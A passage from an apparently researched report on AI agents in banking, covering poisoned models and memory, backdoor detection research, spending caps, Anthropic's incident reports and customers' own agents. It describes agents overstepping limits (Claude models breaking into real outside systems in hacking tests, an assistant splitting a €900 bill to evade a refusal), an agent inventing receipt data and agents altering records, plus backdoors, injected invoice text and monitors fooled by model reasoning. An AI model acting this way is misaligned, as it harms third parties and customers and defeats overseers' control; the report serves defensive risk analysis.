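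A hash from the download page gives little protection if an intruder controls the page, because the intruder can replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is stronger, because the publisher creates it with a secret key and the bank verifies it with a public key that it obtained separately. An intruder on the download site can replace the model but can't sign the replacement without the secret key. The signature identifies who released the file, but a publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

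Hashes and signatures work best for files that should stay the same. An agent's memory changes whenever the agent saves a useful note, so a changed hash there is little evidence of corruption.

### Separated duties over training

Some damage comes from people with permission to make changes, as when an analyst relabels fraudulent transactions as genuine. The bank can limit what one person can do by having different people label the data, approve it for training and release the finished model. The software account that runs training should be able to read the approved data but not edit it. Someone outside the training team should keep a separate test set and confirm its labels independently, so that the same false labels don't corrupt both the model and its test.

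Reviewing a random sample of changes may not be enough. Suppose analysts change 1,000 labels from "fraud" to "genuine" in a quarter, and five of the changes are dishonest. A reviewer who checks 100 at random has only about a 41% chance of seeing even one of the five:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If each check takes three minutes, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours a quarter. A large bank can spare that time for a model that screens every payment. A smaller bank could check every change above a certain amount, along with any analyst or merchant with an unusually high number of changes. None of this stops two employees who collude, or a customer who falsely reports a genuine payment as fraud.

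### Quarantine for new reference documents

A document can affect an assistant's answers as soon as the assistant can find it in a search. New documents should therefore go first to a holding area that the live assistant can't search. Software there can extract the text exactly as the model would receive it, including any text a person wouldn't see on the page, and show a reviewer how each document differs from the version it replaces.

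The reviewer then asks a test copy of the assistant some questions with known answers, such as the fee for an instant transfer. This would catch last year's fee schedule, which contains nothing malicious and so would pass a scan for attacks. Someone other than the person who submitted the document approves its release.

Quarantine delays urgent corrections, so the bank needs a faster route for them that still requires a second person. Quarantine also can't work for an invoice that a customer wants to pay immediately. That invoice should be available only in the customer's conversation and never enter the shared document store.

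### Expiry and review of memory

Gadgil and colleagues recommend separating memory by trust level, so that a note can supply facts but can't override safety rules. They also recommend explicit review of changes to the most influential files, and stricter checks when a session begins.

Each note the payments assistant saves should include its source and date. Ordinary code can block the assistant from saving account numbers that come from invoices, since the bank already keeps reliable payment records. The app can show customers what the assistant has saved and let them delete it. Customers might spot a wrong nickname or a payee they don't know, but few would notice one wrong digit in an account number.

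Expiry limits the damage from notes that nobody checks. If a false account number stays in memory and no other control stops it, a customer who pays a €380 bill every month loses €4,560 in a year. With a 90-day expiry, the loss is about €1,140. The 90 days must run from when the assistant saved the note. If each use restarted the 90 days, the false number would never expire, because the customer uses it every month. The assistant also mustn't renew an old note by copying it into a new one. The drawback of expiry is that customers have to repeat some preferences every three months.

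### Comparison with a clean version

If the bank trusts an earlier version of a model, it can compare the new version with it. For example, a team might run the old and new versions of a fraud model on the same 100,000 payments and find that they disagree on 600. Disagreements scattered across many kinds of payment are normal after retraining. But if 400 of the 600 involve one merchant and the new version approves all 400, someone should examine the training labels for that merchant's payments. The team can also retrain the model without a suspect batch of data and see whether the difference disappears.

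Language models are harder to compare, because a backdoor may not show in any reply the bank thinks to test. Researchers have begun to compare the models' internal numbers instead. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights and compared each altered model with the original. Their methods turn the differences into ranked lists of words. The best method ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

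A bank couldn't yet rely on this detector. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas a bank would have to interpret the lists without that knowledge. Some suspicious words also appeared when the researchers trained a harmless model on the same prompts. An attacker who knew the methods could hide a backdoor from some of them, and no single method resisted both of the evasions the researchers tried. The comparison also needs a clean original model. If the original training data was poisoned, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, both versions contain the backdoor and the comparison may not reveal it.

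*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of searching for the trigger that recovered part of it in all 14 ordinary cases. The models tested were small and old, and an attacker who adapted to the method could defeat it.

Microsoft's scanner does not need a clean version of the model. It can detect a backdoor because poisoned models tend to reproduce fragments of the examples that planted it, and because part of a trigger often works as well as the whole. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare.

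The scanner is likely to perform worse when the harmful behaviour varies. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model with a hidden behaviour related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to that behaviour. The test covered only one step of the scanner's method, on one model.

Microsoft advises against treating the scanner as a complete defence. The scanner needs access to the model's weights, so a bank can use it on a model it has downloaded but not on one it can reach only through a supplier's API. If the model is available only through an API, the bank can ask the supplier what checks it has run but can't repeat them.

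### Rollback

When the bank finds corruption, it should return to a version of the model from before the damage began, which may be much older than the previous version. Suppose an insider starts labelling frauds as legitimate in March, the bank retrains its fraud model every month, and nobody notices until September. If the bank keeps only the last three versions, all of them are corrupted. It should keep some versions, and the data used to train them, for longer than such damage could plausibly go unnoticed.

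If the false labels remain, the next retraining will corrupt the restored model again. The bank has to stop automatic retraining, correct the labels and then train again. Similarly, after the bank removes a bad reference document, the assistant may still have a copy of its contents in memory. If the bank has recorded where each note in memory came from, it can delete only the notes from that document instead of erasing every customer's saved preferences.

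Further training on clean data is not a dependable substitute for rollback. It slowly weakened a backdoor in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived all the later training. More specialised methods have removed some backdoors in tests, but they are not guaranteed to work in general. If the bank has no clean version of a language model to restore, replacing the model is safer than trying to repair it.

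## Keeping the bank's own agents within their authority

An agent can do harm even if its model is sound, its memory is clean and no attacker has written anything it reads. It may log in with valid credentials, call approved tools and finish its task, but do something nobody at the bank would have agreed to. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that such actions can be hard to spot as they happen and the problems can compound while the agent keeps working in the bank's systems.

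### Harm without an attacker

Requests leave a lot unsaid. For example, a customer tells the payments assistant to "settle up with the plumber", who has sent one invoice for €380 and another for €120 that the customer is disputing. The assistant prepares both payments. That is a fair reading of the words, but a friend who knew about the dispute would have paid only the €380 invoice.

An agent that can't complete a task may produce a result that only looks successful. *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (Kleppe, Mills and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in which an agent had to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet. It couldn't process the receipts, so it invented plausible records, including restaurant names. In a loan file, an invented income figure would pass any check that looks only for empty fields.

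An agent may also try to work around a restriction as if it were a technical fault. "Service unavailable" and "limit exceeded" both reach the model as a line of text after a failed tool call. Ordinary software usually stops or retries the same step after an error, but an agent looks for another way to complete the task, as the assistant did when it split a €900 bill into two payments of €450. This behaviour is useful when a server is down but harmful when the bank has refused the payment.

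Repeating a payment is a more mundane failure. The assistant sends a payment order, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the assistant sends the order again, so the customer pays twice. The usual remedy is to give each order a unique reference so that the payment system can recognise and refuse a second copy. With an agent, ordinary code has to derive that reference from the bill, because the model might make up a new one for each attempt, and the payment system would then treat the two orders as different payments.

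Agents can also pass errors to one another. Deloitte describes a chain for financial-crime work in which agents research a customer and review transactions, and another agent writes up the findings. A human then validates the report, and a further agent files it with the authorities. If the first agent picks the wrong one of two customers called Maria Rossi, the others may do their work without error, and the human will receive a clear, consistent report about the wrong person.

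In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, the consultant Blair Sammons says that one issue in each of two models can become 412 issues, though the number is a figure of speech. In a simple chain of agents, the chance of a mistake compounds with each agent, as it does with each step of a long task. Errors multiply much faster when many tasks reuse the same output. A wrong address in a customer's record, for example, can mislead every agent that later reads it. Agents should therefore pass on customer numbers and links to the original records, so that the next agent can check the information against those records.

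### Anthropic's incident reports

The best-documented cases of agents exceeding their authority involve Claude models made by the AI developer Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. A partner company had built exercises in which Claude had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

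Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

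The other two cases involved an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model carried on most of the time. The early Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) was the first account of three of these cases. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a willingness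 to risk harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned one.

An experiment supports the finding of bias. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool outputs one at a time, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a further case, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the UK AI Security Institute's own tests of hacking skills. The model was again running without its usual safeguards. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened. Anthropic plans to assess this case separately. It has agreed to an independent investigation of the other four by METR, an organisation that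 evaluates AI models.

### What carries over to a bank

None of this happened in a bank's systems. Anthropic considers the behaviour in the September report unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, far longer than it takes to pay a bill. The reports also don't provide an error rate that a bank could use. Anthropic found the four incidents among about 481 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million of those showed possible signs of internet access.

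The weaknesses in the set-up are more relevant to banks. The set-up relied on a sentence in the instructions instead of an actual barrier, and Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. If a bank's assistant must not read other customers' accounts, the access system has to enforce that.

Opus 4.7 also treated a system it could reach as one it was allowed to use. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Written limits are therefore worth having, but a bank can't rely on them alone.

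The early Opus 4.6 had no way to abandon its task, and the agent with the expense receipts may have had no acceptable way to report failure. A bank can give each agent a tool for handing impossible tasks to a person. The bank should also avoid judging agents by completion rates alone, because a team that judges only by completion rates will tend to favour versions that never give up.

Newer models misbehave less often, but the problem remains. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these results predict behaviour outside a simulation. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious, so a bank shouldn't expect its own tests to reveal everything an agent might do.

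### Identity and permissions

Each agent needs its own identity in the bank's systems. If it uses an employee's login, the access log records the agent's actions as the employee's. If it shares an account with other software, the bank can't disable that account to stop the agent without also stopping the other software.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes a verifiable identity for each agent, so that firms can tell who is acting, on whose behalf and with what authority. The review also covers consumers' agents, but all three facts belong in a bank's log of its own agents' actions. The UK does not yet define agent identity, and the review warns that separate industry standards may not work together. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework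 covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. A bank that builds its own identity scheme now should therefore expect to revise it.

Under least privilege, the agent gets only the data and powers its task needs. The payments assistant can do only what both its role and the customer's own permissions allow. Its role covers viewing transactions and preparing payments. If Anna asks for help, the assistant can do these things only with her accounts, and it can't bypass a second signature required on a joint account. Its tools should be equally narrow. A tool that prepares a payment to one of the customer's existing payees leaves less room for error than one that sends any amount to any account.

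Permissions should also expire. When Anna asks the assistant to pay a €380 bill, the access system can issue a permission for one payment of that amount to that payee, valid for five minutes. If the assistant later gets stuck in a loop, it can't keep making payments, because the permission has been used or has expired. This works only if the agent can't renew the permission itself. But a permission may expire halfway through a long job, so the bank has to plan for unfinished work.

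The Dubai Financial Services Authority's research paper *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), which is not a statement of the regulator's policy, similarly focuses on the deployed system instead of the model. It considers what the system can access, what authority it has and which critical operations it can affect. A model that is safe in one system could therefore be dangerous in another.

### Rules outside the model

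The more freedom an agent has, the more important it is that something other than its model controls what it may do. Anthropic uses classifiers to block dangerous autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code, and found that they would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. In the payments assistant, the program that prepares payment orders can use fixed rules to limit what the agent may do.

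That program should ignore the agent's reasons. Anthropic also tested monitors that examine a model's written reasoning afterwards. They missed the Mythos 5 case because they concluded from the reasoning that the surroundings were simulated and no real harm was occurring. A rule that compares an amount with a limit avoids this weakness because it does not use the agent's reasoning.

A refusal should also end the task. If the program only returns an error, the agent may keep trying variations until one gets through a gap in the rules. The agent must have no access to the rules, including through a general database tool that can reach the table where the bank stores its limits.

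Rules about single actions can still miss the combined result of several actions. The Dubai paper asks whether a firm controls intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. When the assistant split the €900 bill, the bank controlled only the actions. To control the outcome, the program can assign a number to each uploaded invoice, require every payment to include its invoice's number, and total the payments for each invoice. The assistant might still attach the second payment to the wrong invoice, so the program should also total what the customer has paid the same plumber that week. This will sometimes block two genuine bills, which the customer can then pay by hand.

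### Limits on single payments and on totals

Limits protect the bank even when it hasn't foreseen the error. Suppose the payments assistant handles 2,000 payments a day across all customers, each of at most €500, and makes a mistake in one payment in 1,000. Ignoring any errors that customers catch before they tap to approve, the expected daily amount at risk is at most:

2,000 × 0.001 × €500 = €1,000

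This calculation is useful for a bank's budget but is little help in estimating losses on its worst day. Fifty clerks seldom make the same mistake on the same morning, but all copies of the assistant use the same model, instructions and code. If an update makes the assistant misread the account number on every invoice, all 2,000 payments could go wrong, putting €1 million at risk even with the limit of €500 per payment.

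A €50,000 cap on the assistant's total daily payments would stop it after 100 payments of €500. The bank can also add a cap per payee, which stops payments sooner when a fault sends all the money to one account.

| Fault | Payments affected | Most that is at risk in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate errors, 1 in 1,000 | About 2 on average | About €1,000 on average |
| One shared fault, no total cap | 2,000 | €1,000,000 |
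| One shared fault, €50,000 total cap | 100 | €50,000 |
| One shared fault that pays a single account, €2,000 cap per payee | 4 | €2,000 |

The total cap also restricts legitimate payments. If they average €100, a normal day's payments total €200,000, and the assistant would reach the €50,000 cap a quarter of the way through its work. The bank could instead use the cap as a checkpoint. After each €50,000, the software would pause the assistant until an employee had checked a sample of recent payments and released the next €50,000. This means three pauses on a normal day. Any sample will reveal a fault that affects every payment. If the fault affects only 5% of payments, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one affected payment (1 − 0.95²⁰). Energy companies and other large billers would need a higher cap per payee.

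The cap can fail if several copies of the assistant work at once. Say the day's total stands at €49,500 when 20 copies check it. Each finds room for another €500, all 20 pay, and the total reaches €59,500. The program must therefore reserve amounts against the cap one request at a time, and release each payment only after its amount is reserved.

The number of errors is itself a useful warning. If errors are independent and average two a day, ten or more would occur in one day about once in 20,000 days. A bank that confirms ten wrong payments in a day should therefore assume they share a cause and stop the assistant before identifying that cause.

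### When human approval becomes a formality

If a bank required an employee to approve every payment, one person reviewing 2,000 payments in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each. At two minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours and require more than eight full-time employees.

Even with enough staff, the bank would struggle to tell whether reviewers were paying attention. Approval rates would barely help, because if 1 payment in 1,000 contains an error, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of payments and a reviewer who never looks approves 100%. A better test is to add dummy payments with known faults to the queue, marked so that the payment system will never send them. If reviewers reject only 6 out of 20 dummy payments, they are probably missing most real errors of the same kind.

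Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent has misread an invoice, its summary will repeat the mistake and may explain it convincingly. The approval screen should show the original invoice next to the payee's details from the bank's records. In Anthropic's experiment, the copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence without the task history did a better job of judging it, and the same may be true of human reviewers who haven't first read the agent's explanation.

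Banks complain that the rules are unclear. UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, points out that the EU's AI Act and data protection law contain provisions on human involvement. These can seem fundamentally incompatible with using agents, which firms adopt so that people don't have to take every step.

IBM's *Beyond the black box* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the conflict. It notes that regulators want human oversight to be "meaningful, not ceremonial", but argues that agents work too fast for people to review every action. It says that in many cases people should instead design and enforce limits on what agents can do. IBM sells technology for managing AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it for routine payments. UK firms seem to be moving the same way. In the Bank of England survey that DIGIT reported, about twice as many firms had agents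 that acted within predefined rules as had agents that needed approval for certain actions.

But limits cover only what their designers foresaw, and some actions are serious enough that a person should approve them first. Approval is most worthwhile for actions the bank can't undo, such as a large instant transfer to a new payee or a report to the authorities about a customer. If 40 of the 2,000 payments need approval, a reviewer can spend four minutes on each and finish in under three hours. A request that nobody answers should lapse, because an agent that can proceed after an hour without a reply doesn't really need approval.

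The customer's tap remains useful because only the customer knows that one of the plumber's invoices is in dispute. But a customer who sees one odd payment can't tell that the same thing is happening to 1,999 others, so the bank has to watch the total across customers.

### Logs that allow reconstruction

To discover that the assistant has split a bill, an investigator needs not only the access log but also the customer's request, the invoice text the model read, and each tool call with its result. The log should also record the model version, the rules the program applied, and who approved the payment and what they saw. This text might take up 80 kilobytes per payment, or 160 megabytes a day, which costs little to store. Privacy is a greater concern, since the log holds customers' invoices and conversations, so it needs its own access controls and deletion dates.

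The agent should not be able to edit its own log. Anthropic's alignment researchers have published case studies of agents altering records and mislabelling transcripts. The model's written reasoning is worth keeping, but only as a record of what it wrote. Anthropic relied too heavily on such reasoning in July and had to revise its account in September.

Anthropic's search also shows the value of keeping complete records. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January that the company found only in August. Anthropic could then search far more widely because it still had the transcripts. A bank can't read everything as it happens either. In QA Financial's *Testing autonomy*, Sukrit Kalia recommends that continuous monitoring give priority to financial operations, changes to data and privileged access.

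### How much autonomy bankers accept

Surveys differ on how much autonomy financial firms already give AI agents. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of firms reported broadly autonomous agents. The results probably differ because "autonomy" means different things in the two surveys. An agent that pays bills within fixed rules could count as autonomous in the first survey but not as broadly autonomous in the second.

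Some bankers stress what agents make possible. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, Teresa Heitsenrether, JPMorganChase's chief data and analytics officer, compares how models now work to how a person does research and uses tools to solve a problem. The article also describes banks working on data governance and setting up monitoring to prepare for agents. Ilyasov, Singh and colleagues at Deloitte report that one in three financial institutions is budgeting for agents, and that many are creating new roles to supervise them.

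Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk-technology company CompatibL, argues in Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant* that banks should watch advanced models as closely as they watch for rogue traders, fraudsters and hackers, because an agent may lie and hide its behaviour. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can't trust*, also calls for a more adversarial approach, but bases this on the uncertainty inherent in generative AI.

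Anthropic's evidence partly supports Sokol. The company found no concealment in the four incidents, but when questioned later, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. A bank can set limits without settling whether its agent is deceptive or confused, since a €50,000 cap works equally well in both cases. The question matters more for monitoring, because a bank can't rely on reports from an agent that might lie.

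Regulators worry most about speed and responsibility. In The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use existing rules, including those that hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* likewise traces the difficulty, and ultimately the liability, to delegation. The FCA set out its expectations in November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator's main concern is agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that it also wants agents to have clear limits.

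Banks also have a commercial reason for caution. The Star cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies across all industries will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value. A bank that gives an agent wide powers before knowing whether the agent is worth keeping takes on the risk without a matching benefit.

A more defensible approach is to start with narrow authority and extend it as evidence accumulates. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 payments would be error-free only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A bank that has carefully checked 3,000 payments and found no errors therefore has reasonable evidence that the rate is lower, and might raise the limit per payment. This evidence applies only to the version and kinds of payment it checked. It gives little indication of whether a later update might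 introduce a shared fault, so the bank should keep the total cap when it raises the other limits.

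## Dealing with customers' AI agents inside bank accounts

A bank can give its own agents narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, but it has no such control over an agent that a customer brings. Suppose Anna uses a technology company's AI assistant to handle her email and bills. She gives it her bank username and password and asks it to pay the plumber. The bank did not choose the assistant's model, can't see its instructions and has no log of what the assistant read before logging in. The bank sees only the requests that reach its website or app.

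This agent can also do more than the bank's own payments assistant, which can prepare payments only up to a limit and only to accounts that pass a check. With Anna's login, the agent can do everything she can do online, which may include adding a payee, raising a limit or changing the phone number on the account.

### The Axios report

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which the news site Axios published on 22 October, brought the problem to wide attention. It cited unnamed sources who said that large US banks had found unauthorised outside agents operating inside customers' accounts. "Unauthorised" generally means that the bank had not agreed to the access. The customer had usually given the agent permission and login details, although most banks require customers to log in themselves.

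The sources also said some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's activity. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether an agent had a customer's authorisation or had "gone rogue".

That difficulty weakens the claim that agents acted on their own. If a bank can't see what the customer told the agent, an unusual transfer might be the agent's mistake, an attacker's work or what the customer wanted. Mills doesn't say how many cases there were or describe a specific loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", while sources said it had begun blocking outside agents. Both statements can be true, since a bank may block agents as a precaution.

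The restrictions are better documented than the incidents. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said within one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) confirmed in November that US banks had been blocking these agents from operating in accounts and making transactions.

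### Why a correct password does not show who is acting

When Anna logs in, the bank's server checks her password and issues a session token, a long random string that her browser attaches to each later request. The server treats any request with a valid token as Anna's. An agent that controls her browser uses the same token.

Four different situations can therefore produce the same request to pay €380:

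- Anna makes the payment herself.
- Her agent makes it because she asked.
- Her agent makes it because of an instruction injected into an email.
- A thief's agent makes it after logging in with her stolen password.

The password is correct in all four cases, so checking it doesn't help the bank tell them apart. A one-time code stops a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop Anna's agent if she passes the code on or lets the agent read her messages. A fingerprint check shows that she was present at login, but the agent can take over a second later.

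Banks can look for other signs of an agent, such as typing speed or the network address a request comes from. *Know Your Agent*, a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital (Loosemore, 2026), notes that some cloud-based agents now sign their traffic, which makes them easy to recognise. Others work inside the user's own browser, phone or app session and may look exactly like the customer.

Even a perfect detector of software couldn't tell whether an agent was following Anna's request or an attacker's instruction, because the agent runs the same code at the same speed in both cases. Anna's conversation with her agent would show whether a payment was genuine or misdirected, but the bank doesn't have that conversation. A detector might also block a blind customer whose accessibility software operates the website.

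### Blocking and read-only access

The simplest response is to block the agents. Citi does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in its digital banking services, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). JPMorgan is keeping them out until it has built its own tools to protect customers, citing the risk of "rogue agents", possibly thousands of them.

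A bank can block only the agents it recognises. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Meta's Muse, a personal assistant launched in September, dozens of times a week, but the number of Muse's attempts that passed as ordinary customers is unknown. Turning away every agent that identifies itself may also give developers a reason to make their agents look like people.

Read-only access lets an agent see an account but not act on it. Most banks have allowed this or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and many already give budgeting apps such as Quicken similar access. The agent should connect through a separate data feed with its own credentials, so that the customer never has to share a password. If Anna's agent also has her password, she has only its developer's promise that it won't act on her account.

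An agent with read access to a customer's transactions can reveal them to others. It can also read an instruction in a payment reference, as the bank's assistant did in the bunq test, and then act on it in the customer's email, where the bank has no controls. The bank could leave payment references out of the feed by default, but the feed would then be less useful for budgeting.

Read-only access can also strain a bank's systems. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) quotes a JPMorgan employee's memo complaining that data aggregators, which connect accounts to outside apps, were "massively taxing our systems". The aggregators fetched data several times a day even when customers weren't using the apps. Bank of America's customers log in about twice every three days on average. An agent that checked the balance every hour would connect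 about 36 times as often, so a bank needs to limit how often agents can make requests as well as what they can request.

### Separate credentials for agents

With separate credentials, an agent identifies itself and proves what the customer has allowed it to do. Loosemore recommends checking the digital signature of the company that runs the agent, then whether the customer's permission covers the exact action and is still valid, and finally the organisation's own limits. For the plumber's bill, this could work as follows:

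1. Anna logs in to the bank's app herself and allows her agent to make one payment of up to €400 to the plumber before Friday.
2. The bank records the permission and links it to the public key of the company that runs the agent.
3. The agent sends a payment request, signed with the company's secret key.
4. The bank checks the signature, the payee, the amount and the date against the permission, then applies its own limits.
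5. The bank makes the payment and sends Anna a receipt, with a way to cancel any remaining permission.

The signature shows which company's agent sent the request, but not that the agent interpreted Anna's instructions correctly or that nobody manipulated it. The permission protects her because, if injected text makes the agent request a payment to a different account, the payee won't match the one in the permission, even though the signature is valid. A vague permission, such as "pay my bills", would protect her much less.

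Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which develops authentication standards, describes a similar arrangement in which an agent can identify the verified person who authorised it to do particular things. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that Shikiar thinks banks are right to limit or refuse access until such credentials exist. FIDO's members would benefit from wider use of its standards, but the argument is sound because a bank can't check a permission it has no reliable way to read.

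Standards for identifying agents and tracing delegation are unfinished. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reported on 1 December that several groups were still discussing how to do both at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. NIST is publishing a series on the same subject, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

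Digital identity for people also varies by country. Sweden and Norway have BankID, and EU members must offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, though Daly reports doubts that all will meet the deadline. The US has left digital identity to the states. A bank can start sooner by issuing credentials that work only with its own accounts, since it already knows its customers, but developers would then have to support a different system for every bank.

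Identifying an agent can also reduce the customer's privacy. Flanagan asks what identification means for the person behind the agent. If Anna's agent used one permanent identifier everywhere, banks and shops could combine their records of her. Using a different identifier for each organisation would make that harder.

### Confirmation by the customer

Albu reports that Bank of America believes a human should approve money leaving an account. The bank can ask for this approval without knowing whether a person or an agent requested the payment. The other responses work well only against agents the bank recognises. The table shows this for an attacker who tries to redirect Anna's €380.

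| Response | If the bank recognises the agent | If the agent passes as Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The agent can't enter the account | It has all of Anna's powers |
| Read-only access | It can see data but can't pay | It has all of Anna's powers |
| Separate credentials | It can pay only within its permission | It has all of Anna's powers |
| Confirmation of each payment | Anna can refuse the false payee | Anna can refuse the false payee |

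EU rules already require something close to this for most online payments. The customer has to approve each payment with at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and the approval is valid only for that amount and payee. Exemptions include some small payments and trusted payees, so a bank might narrow them when it suspects an agent is acting.

Confirmation doesn't protect a customer if the agent can give it for her. An agent that controls Anna's phone might read a code from a notification and enter it, so the last step should need something the agent can't supply, such as her fingerprint or a separate device. The screen should show the payee's details from the bank's records, as with the bank's own agents.

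The bank must also require approval for changes that make later theft easier. If an agent can replace the phone number on the account without approval, it can have future codes sent elsewhere. New payees, higher limits and new devices need the same approval, including when the request comes through a call centre.

A customer who has to confirm every small purchase may stop reading the requests, so confirmation works best alongside separate credentials. A €12 subscription within an existing permission could go through with only a receipt, while a first payment to a new account would need Anna's approval.

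### The arguments for access and for restriction

The first argument for allowing access is that customers have a right to decide who helps with their money. An agent could compare savings rates, notice a duplicate bill or help someone who finds a banking app hard to use. In research by PYMNTS, 37% of the heaviest AI users said they rely on AI more than on anything else to handle their money. That group is probably much keener on agents than most customers, but the finding suggests that a ban won't end the demand. PYMNTS also found that consumers want an agent to ask before it completes a purchase.

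The other argument is about competition. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned in a report that agents could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. According to the same report, which Albu cites, paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings.

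Banks therefore have a reason besides security to keep agents out, and they have told regulators that they could lose deposits. JPMorgan is also building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' idle money. The fraud risk is still real. Apollo's economist also sees a danger to the wider financial system, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans.

How a bank treats agents' transfers to the customer's own savings account elsewhere would help show which motive matters more. These transfers carry less fraud risk than payments to strangers, though a criminal could open an account in the customer's name. If a bank let agents pay shops but not move savings to a verified account at a competitor, concern about fraud alone would hardly explain the policy.

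The case for restricting agents rests on fraud, privacy and unclear liability. In September, six major banks warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). This is evidence of concern rather than of measured losses. The problem extends beyond logins, because a shopping agent with a stored card number can spend money without entering the bank's website. A bank that blocks agents at login still has to decide which of their card payments to accept.

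For now, restricting agents' payments is the stronger position in the US, because many banks there have no reliable way to check an agent's permission. That problem is a weaker argument against read-only access through a proper data feed, and it will become less persuasive as credentials improve. Several bank executives told Mills that they see a need for a middle ground because customers will want to use agents.

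### What the OCC's framework says about outside agents

The November framework for US bank examiners deals mainly with AI that banks use themselves, but it also mentions outside agents. Morrison Foerster writes that, under operational resilience, a bank may document and test how it would detect, contain and suspend more consequential or autonomous systems and recover from a failure. This documentation and testing may address "external SI agents that interact through bank channels".

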